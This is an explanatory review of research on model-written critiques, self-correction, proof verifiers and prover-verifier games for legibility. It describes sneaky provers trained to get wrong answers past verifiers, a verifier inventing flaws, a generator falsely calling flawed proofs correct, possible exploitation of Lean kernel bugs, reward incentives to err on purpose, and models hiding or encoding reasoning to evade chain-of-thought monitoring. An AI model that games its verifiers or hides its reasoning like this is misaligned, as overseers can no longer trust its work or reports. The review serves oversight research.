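Jacob Hilton had suggested that models could write critiques to help people find the weak points in long answers. Other OpenAI researchers tested the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, June 2022). They trained models to summarise texts and to find fault with summaries. They were concerned that a model trained on human approval might learn to give answers whose flaws reviewers consistently miss.

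### Critique, discrimination and refinement

One of their texts is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. It ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a character in a video game. The task is to summarise the setting, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. Saunders and colleagues built three further tasks on such summaries:

- Discrimination is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the summary has a flaw. Here the answer is yes.
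- Critique puts the flaw into words: the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.
- Refinement produces a better summary, which places the kingdom "in the video game Minecraft".

The team trained a single model on human-written examples of each task, so the model had the same information when it criticised a summary as when it wrote one.

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. With the critiques, labellers found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

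Labellers might have accepted false critiques, so the team also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the flaws reported without help to be valid, and 71% of those reported with help. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though, and checking a summary of a short text isn't very hard. The results may not carry over to tasks that people can hardly judge.

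Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could use critiques to improve their own summaries. The larger models improved their summaries by revising them, while the smallest barely improved theirs or made them worse. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the one the model scored highest seemed to work at least as well. The researchers concluded that critiques may not be a competitive way to improve answers when the amount of computing is equal.

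### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

A critique can help a person only if the model can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared generation, discrimination and critique on the same scale. The score for generation is the average quality of one answer. For discrimination, the model samples two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen.

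One measure is how often the chosen answer beats an answer picked at random from the same two. Choosing blindly scores 50%, while a perfect judge scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the chosen answer wins.

Both discrimination and critique generally beat the generator's average, so the models could recognise some of their own poor answers. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. Even large models may have detected problems that they did not state. On artificial tasks, discrimination did better on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension.

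The gap matters for oversight because a person can act on a stated flaw more easily than on an unexplained low score. But some of the discriminator's advantage may have come from cues other than flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest it could recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be poor. A discriminator can also judge a summary without stating a reason, whereas the critique score benefited from a person who rejected false alarms.

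### Constitutional AI: critiques that produce training data

Six months later, Anthropic used critiques to train a model directly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and replaced human labels for harmful outputs with a short list of written principles. They also wanted to fix a problem with their previous assistant, which often dodged sensitive questions because contractors had rewarded evasive answers.

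The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then told to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it writes that hacking the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea.

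The team repeated this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage resembles RLHF, but a model makes the comparisons about harm. Given two answers and a principle, it picks the answer that fits the principle better. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

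Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive answer, while the older assistant had learned from labels that rewarded evasion. At most, the result shows that the method reduced the alignment tax. It does not show that the method made the assistant more capable, since the team measured helpfulness and harm rather than success at difficult tasks.

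The critiques contributed less than the method's design suggests. Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their answers without writing a critique first. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision comes out much the same with or without a critique, the critique is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it.

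### CriticGPT: better labels for code

In June 2024, OpenAI returned to helping human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) distinguishes helping reviewers from self-correction, which tries to improve the model's answer rather than the human judge's assessment of it.

Training a critic is difficult because contractors may overlook the same bugs as the critic, and then they can't tell that its critique is incomplete. To address this, the team had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and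 used it for reinforcement learning. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

When the critic was in use, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

reward model score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented or trivial ones. The team could therefore adjust this trade-off without retraining, although they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

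Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent problems than people did, but contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

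The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the critic may have helped by choosing which answers to review as well as by explaining their flaws.

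CriticGPT is good evidence for better oversight, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code. That would have required running all of RLHF with and without critiques, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics might also introduce consistent biases.

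### When a second look made answers worse

Some researchers had reported large gains from prompting a model to review and correct its answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether its answer needed changing. In each round, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again.

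| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's final drop in accuracy amounts to three questions. Llama-2's drops are far too large to be noise. The main problem was that the models could not reliably judge their own answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

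Earlier studies had avoided this by using the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But the stop signal is a strong hint when questions have only five options. A model that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds and reach about 88%.

Other reported gains depended on weak initial prompts. On a constrained writing task, with prompts from an earlier study, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the more detailed instructions from the later prompts into the first one, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it. They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model critique each other's answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority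 vote over nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

These results are consistent with the earlier successes. Saunders and colleagues had trained their model on human judgements and revisions, and let it keep the original summary if it scored the revision lower. In Constitutional AI, the request for a critique introduced a principle that was absent from the user's prompt. Huang and colleagues tested models that received no such training and no new information, and in 2023 self-correction usually failed under those conditions.

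### SCoRe: training a model to correct itself

In September 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning could teach a model to correct its own answers. In their method, SCoRe, the model solves a problem, is told there might be an error, and tries again. During training, a program compares both answers with the correct one, but the model gets no such feedback in use.

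The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, which failed for two reasons. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. Models also learned to give their best answer first and then barely change it. Ordinary reinforcement learning had this second problem too, because on the training problems a good first answer left unchanged earns as much reward as a successful correction.

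SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, and a strong penalty keeps first answers close to those of the original model. This gives the model mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second answer's reward − first answer's reward)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2, making a right one wrong subtracts 2, and any other outcome leaves the reward unchanged. Over both attempts, a correction scores 3 points, more than the 2 points for being right twice. That could in principle teach a model to give a wrong first answer so that it can correct it. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

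The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
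| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe mainly trained the model to avoid changing right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only slightly, though the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct.

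SCoRe's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. It raised the accuracy of second answers from 41.4% to 64.4%, but the original model's second answers were less accurate than its first. SCoRe's second answer is 2.6 points more accurate than the single answer of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and it takes two attempts to produce. A better test of efficiency allowed 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote in which half of the 32 were corrections raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues therefore found that self-correction improved accuracy for the same number of solutions, which the critiques of 2022 had not clearly shown.

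### DeepSeekMath-V2: a generator that learns from a verifier

SCoRe needs problems with known answers, and proof problems don't have them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a verifier to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The system, released in November 2025, combines this verifier with a second model that checks the verifier's criticisms and a generator that learns from both.

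**The verifier.** The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score. Its reward is

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

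provided that its output follows the required format. Unlike a process reward model, it writes an analysis of the whole proof, and nobody labels each step.

**The meta-verifier.** If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier can earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if it invents the problems it reports. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained just as accurate.

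**The generator.** At first, the generator tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an honest assessment of that proof. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment)

Accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table assumes the correct format and the highest possible rating from the meta-verifier.

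| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |

A generator that produces a flawed proof receives a reward of 0 if it calls the proof sound and 0.24 if it reports the faults correctly. It receives 1 for a correct proof that it identifies as correct, so its best strategy is to find and repair any faults before it finishes. But the verifier judges whether a proof is correct, so a false proof that the verifier accepts also receives 1 if the generator calls it sound. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about faults that the verifier can find.

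**Automatic labelling.** As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples to keep catching them. Experts would have taken too long to label them all, so the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and several meta-verifications checked every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported problems, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

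For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Extra checks don't help with errors the verifier cannot detect.

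Experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both are gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

Shao and colleagues also tested revision without the large search. For each problem on the 2024 IMO shortlist, the generator made 32 separate attempts and could revise each proof up to seven times based on its own assessment. Average quality improved substantially as the limit on revisions rose. The proofs the generator rated highest were also much better than average. However, the team's own verifier graded the proofs, so the results may partly reflect the generator's skill at satisfying the verifier that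 trained it. The team didn't compare revision with using the same computation to write new proofs.

### Can proof verifiers judge the mathematics?

A verifier can score well on a test without following the proofs it grades. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (November 2025) showed this on a widely used set of human-graded proofs. They wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts any other proof that contains a row of three hyphens. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three hyphens.

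The same team trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge proofs. Among the difficult competition proofs it accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them correct. The share rose only from 60% to 63%, within the margin of error. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

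Research in 2026 focused on making training data more varied and reliable. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write proofs in many styles and kept only those on which five judgements from three models agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, method and model, and the team discarded 12 of the 30 audited combinations. Training on the final set of 20,904 proofs raised accuracy on a human-labelled test from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

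This training rewarded only the final verdict, so the written analysis could get worse while the verdict stayed correct. Yang and colleagues found that analyses filled up with loops and repeated phrases, and in the cases they inspected, severe degradation often followed within five to ten training steps. They added another model that withholds the reward when the text is malformed. This keeps the analysis readable, but the mathematics can still be wrong because the added model doesn't check it.

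*LeanPRM* (2026) labelled the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language using Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. This source of labels shares none of the models' blind spots. With the same training method and budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, and they also selected better proofs. But PRM800K mostly contains solutions with a final answer, so some of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from more accurate labels.

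### Which gains need a separately trained verifier?

After training, a model may not need a separate verifier. SCoRe's model corrects its own answers without help, and DeepSeekMath-V2's final generator both writes and checks the proofs in the large search. But both models learned to do this from outside feedback during training. SCoRe's feedback came from a program with the answer key, and DeepSeekMath-V2's came from a verifier that had first learned from mathematicians. Models given neither kind of training nor new information have not shown comparable gains.

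*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 IMO, which used three versions of one model: the general release, a version fine-tuned on proofs and critiques, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. All three write and revise proofs, but only the two specialised versions judge them during the search. The reinforcement learning largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2 but dropped the reward for honest self-assessment. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. That reward is therefore not necessary for a strong result, although the team didn't report a comparison with and without it.

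The team tested repeated revision on 30 problems worth 210 points. Three outside models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the proofs as a jury. Each round's score below counts only the problems for which the system had accepted a proof by then.

| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release alone | 34 | 72 | 93 | 145 |
| Fine-tuned version alone | 70 | 98 | 112 | 147 |
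| Reinforcement learning version alone | 47 | 82 | 109 | 152 |
| All three | 91 | 160 | 167 | 167 |

Each round adds new attempts, so the score would probably improve somewhat even without useful criticism. Another experiment suggests this effect is small. Doubling the reinforcement learning version's first attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised its score by only five points, whereas a round of 128 revisions raised it by 35. The two experiments used different rules for accepting a proof, so the comparison is rough.

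Each single-version system in the table judged its own proofs and still improved greatly. Adding a second judge mainly reduced the number of incorrect proofs accepted. On a set of 300 mostly difficult proofs, the general release accepted 31.6% of the incorrect ones, and the fine-tuned version accepted 4.5%. When both specialised versions had to approve a proof in all 16 of their judgements, the rate fell to 1.1%, because each caught errors that the other missed. This panel also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated this because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas accepting an incorrect one ends the search.

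Using more models to check proofs did not catch every error. At the IMO, both the system's own verifiers and the jury of models from three other companies estimated a score of about 32. They gave too much credit to proofs for two problems, each of which earned one point from the official graders. In the set of 300 proofs, the jury gave 0 to one that the panel had accepted. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three versions of NVIDIA's model had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgements.

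## When legible reasoning costs accuracy

A verifier can approve a false proof, as NVIDIA's models did, or one that a person cannot follow. Training can even make a model more accurate while making its solutions harder to read.

### Four properties of a solution

A solution can contain mistakes and still be legible, as long as a person can spot them. In the flawed solution to x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, for example, a careful reader soon finds the sign error in the second line.

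What counts as correct depends on the task. A proof is correct only if every step is valid, but most experiments on word problems grade only the final answer, so a solution with flawed steps passes if its answer is right.

Legible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted an error into the chain of thought, most answers did not change, so a person could have read the reasoning easily and learned little about where the answer came from.

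*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability with two conditions borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs. Checkability depends on two models. The prover, π, writes solutions, and the verifier, v, gives each one a score from 0 to 1. The function correct(x, z) is 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise.

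Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same kind as π and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

Completeness means that the prover always gives a right answer and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that no similar prover, even one trained to deceive, can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless.

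In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this version of completeness mixes checkability with skill. A prover that fails some problems can never satisfy it, however clear its other solutions are. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is right.

Neither version mentions people or how the model found its answer. In both, whether a solution counts as correct depends only on its final answer, so a complete verifier would have to accept the flawed solution ending in 14. Neural networks can meet these conditions only approximately, and Kirchner and colleagues test soundness with a limited set of attacks.

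### The Riemann hypothesis proof as a test case

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude and published it only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 197 days.

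The proof is correct, and a computer can check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after confirming four things:

- Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent tools.
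- Several independent proof checkers accept every step.

The last check is only as reliable as the software that performs it. In 2026, AI models found bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being told to.

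The remedy was a checker with a proof of its own soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Breitner's supervision and proved that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche's guarantee covers every possible input, whereas Kirchner and colleagues could only test their verifiers against particular provers.

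People still had to read the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. In that version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but 0 is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Some statements also require a lot of reading, such as a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis is an easier case because experts had already vetted its statement.

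The proof was not legible. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no person has read the code through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) adds that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere in mathematics. Faithfulness matters least here, because a formal proof can be valid without retracing how Alpöge and Claude found the argument.

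Much of the original proof's length was unnecessary. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a rewrite that Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted five days later, also with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The same team's more readable edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines, but no less correct.

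Explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language has been slower. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide was 265 pages long and relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses and some results taken from the Lean code.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it and learn from it. The Lean code doesn't meet that definition. But their argument is about what mathematics is for, and it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

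A program could check this proof without a person having to read it, because the theorem has a short, exact statement and every step towards it can be tested. Few other tasks meet both conditions. A person who asks for a research summary or a business plan can't give a checker a formal definition of success, so the reasoning itself has to be readable.

### Training a prover to convince a weaker verifier

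Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to make model-written solutions easier for people to check without collecting large numbers of human judgements. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check, then tested whether people also found them easier to check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing as the prover. They used the GSM8K problems and 100,000 similar ones written by ChatGPT, and never trained the two models on the same problem.

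The team first trained a prover on correct final answers alone. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer to judge them correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

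To keep the solutions legible, the team used a prover-verifier game. A single prover plays two roles, and its prompt specifies which. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
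2. The prover trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, playing each role half the time.

The procedure then resets both models to their original weights and adds the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data. A deception that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next.

The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the prover's role, and minus that difference if it doesn't. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions by the helpful prover, with an average score of 0.5.

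| Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, yet it receives a lower reward than the second, which is wrong but fairly convincing. Because this rule puts being convincing ahead of being correct, it discourages the prover from correct reasoning that the small verifier can't follow, which is one way accuracy could suffer.

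The team also tried the opposite priority, giving a fixed penalty to any answer that didn't suit the role. With this penalty, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

They also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The verifier commits first to a strategy, chosen on the assumption that the prover will exploit any weakness in it. If the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the stable outcomes are exactly those that satisfy completeness and soundness. Language models can represent only some of these functions, and training is not guaranteed to reach a stable outcome.

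### What the verifier learned, and what people could judge

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The same was true of new sneaky provers that the team trained separately. The mistakes also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round gets all the arithmetic right but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and arrives at 75.

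The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and its solutions stayed coherent. Contractors judged these solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations that people had written. Solutions that a weak model could check were easier for people to check too, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements of clarity.

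This worked only with verifiers of certain sizes. Training went much the same way for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute. A verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range made training unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One as large as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility, and did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The team could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, a verifier's approval can usefully replace a person's only if the verifier has roughly the right limitations.

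Another experiment separated the two properties more directly by removing the roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. The human results come from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, so they are weak evidence.

### How large the legibility tax was

According to OpenAI's summary, checkability training achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on final answers alone. Kim and Lee give the accuracies as roughly 60% and 80% respectively, which would put the starting model near 40%.

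Whether this counts as an alignment tax depends on the baseline. Checkability training raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points over the starting model without making solutions harder to judge, but the resulting model was about 20 points less accurate than one trained only to be right. Developers choosing between training methods would compare the two trained models, and Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between them a legibility tax.

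The figure may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the model was also learning to give wrong answers. The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text, so it couldn't do rough work separately before writing a clean solution.

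The result also comes from a single, fairly easy collection of problems with known answers. With a 45-second limit, the test measures how well people check in a hurry, and someone with ten minutes might have managed to check the messier solutions. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, while solutions were still readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

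### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. This would preserve accuracy and avoid putting direct training pressure on the chain of thought. They feared that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tried the idea in February 2026 by training a solver on correct answers and then freezing it. A faithful translator receives the solver's work and writes a checkable solution that must keep the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which is also given the right answer, writes a convincing solution with a wrong one. A small verifier learns to tell good solutions from bad. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator gets a negative reward for an unusually convincing translation.

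| System | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This mostly follows from the design, because a translator that copies the final answer can hardly lose accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

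The models were small and old. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The 22.3% is also a poor measure of how much legibility reduces accuracy, because Kim and Lee's single prover could not reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator also use more computation than the single prover, because they write two texts for each problem.

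In this experiment, Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the argument is completely different. This may be all a reader needs for a maths problem, because a sound argument proves the answer wherever the argument came from. But a tidy explanation written afterwards could seriously mislead someone trying to find out why a model took some action.

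### Keeping reasoning in ordinary text

DeepSeek saw a smaller drop in performance when it rewarded R1 for a narrower kind of legibility, keeping to one language. The reward equalled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the chosen language. This helps a reader who knows only English, but a chain of thought can stick to English and still be very hard to follow.

A more drastic change would be for models to reason without words. An ordinary language model turns its internal state into one word fragment at a time and reads that fragment back before producing the next. In hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back in directly. A fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Hidden-state reasoning might therefore be more efficient, and developers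 who stuck to text would then face another legibility tax.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two main ways monitoring could become impossible. A model might not write down its reasoning, or it might write it in an encoded form. The roadmap suggests that a separate system might sometimes recover readable reasoning from a model that doesn't provide it. Such a system would resemble Kim and Lee's translator, but it would have to recover the reasoning the model actually used, which is harder than preserving its answer.

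### How readable reasoning is today

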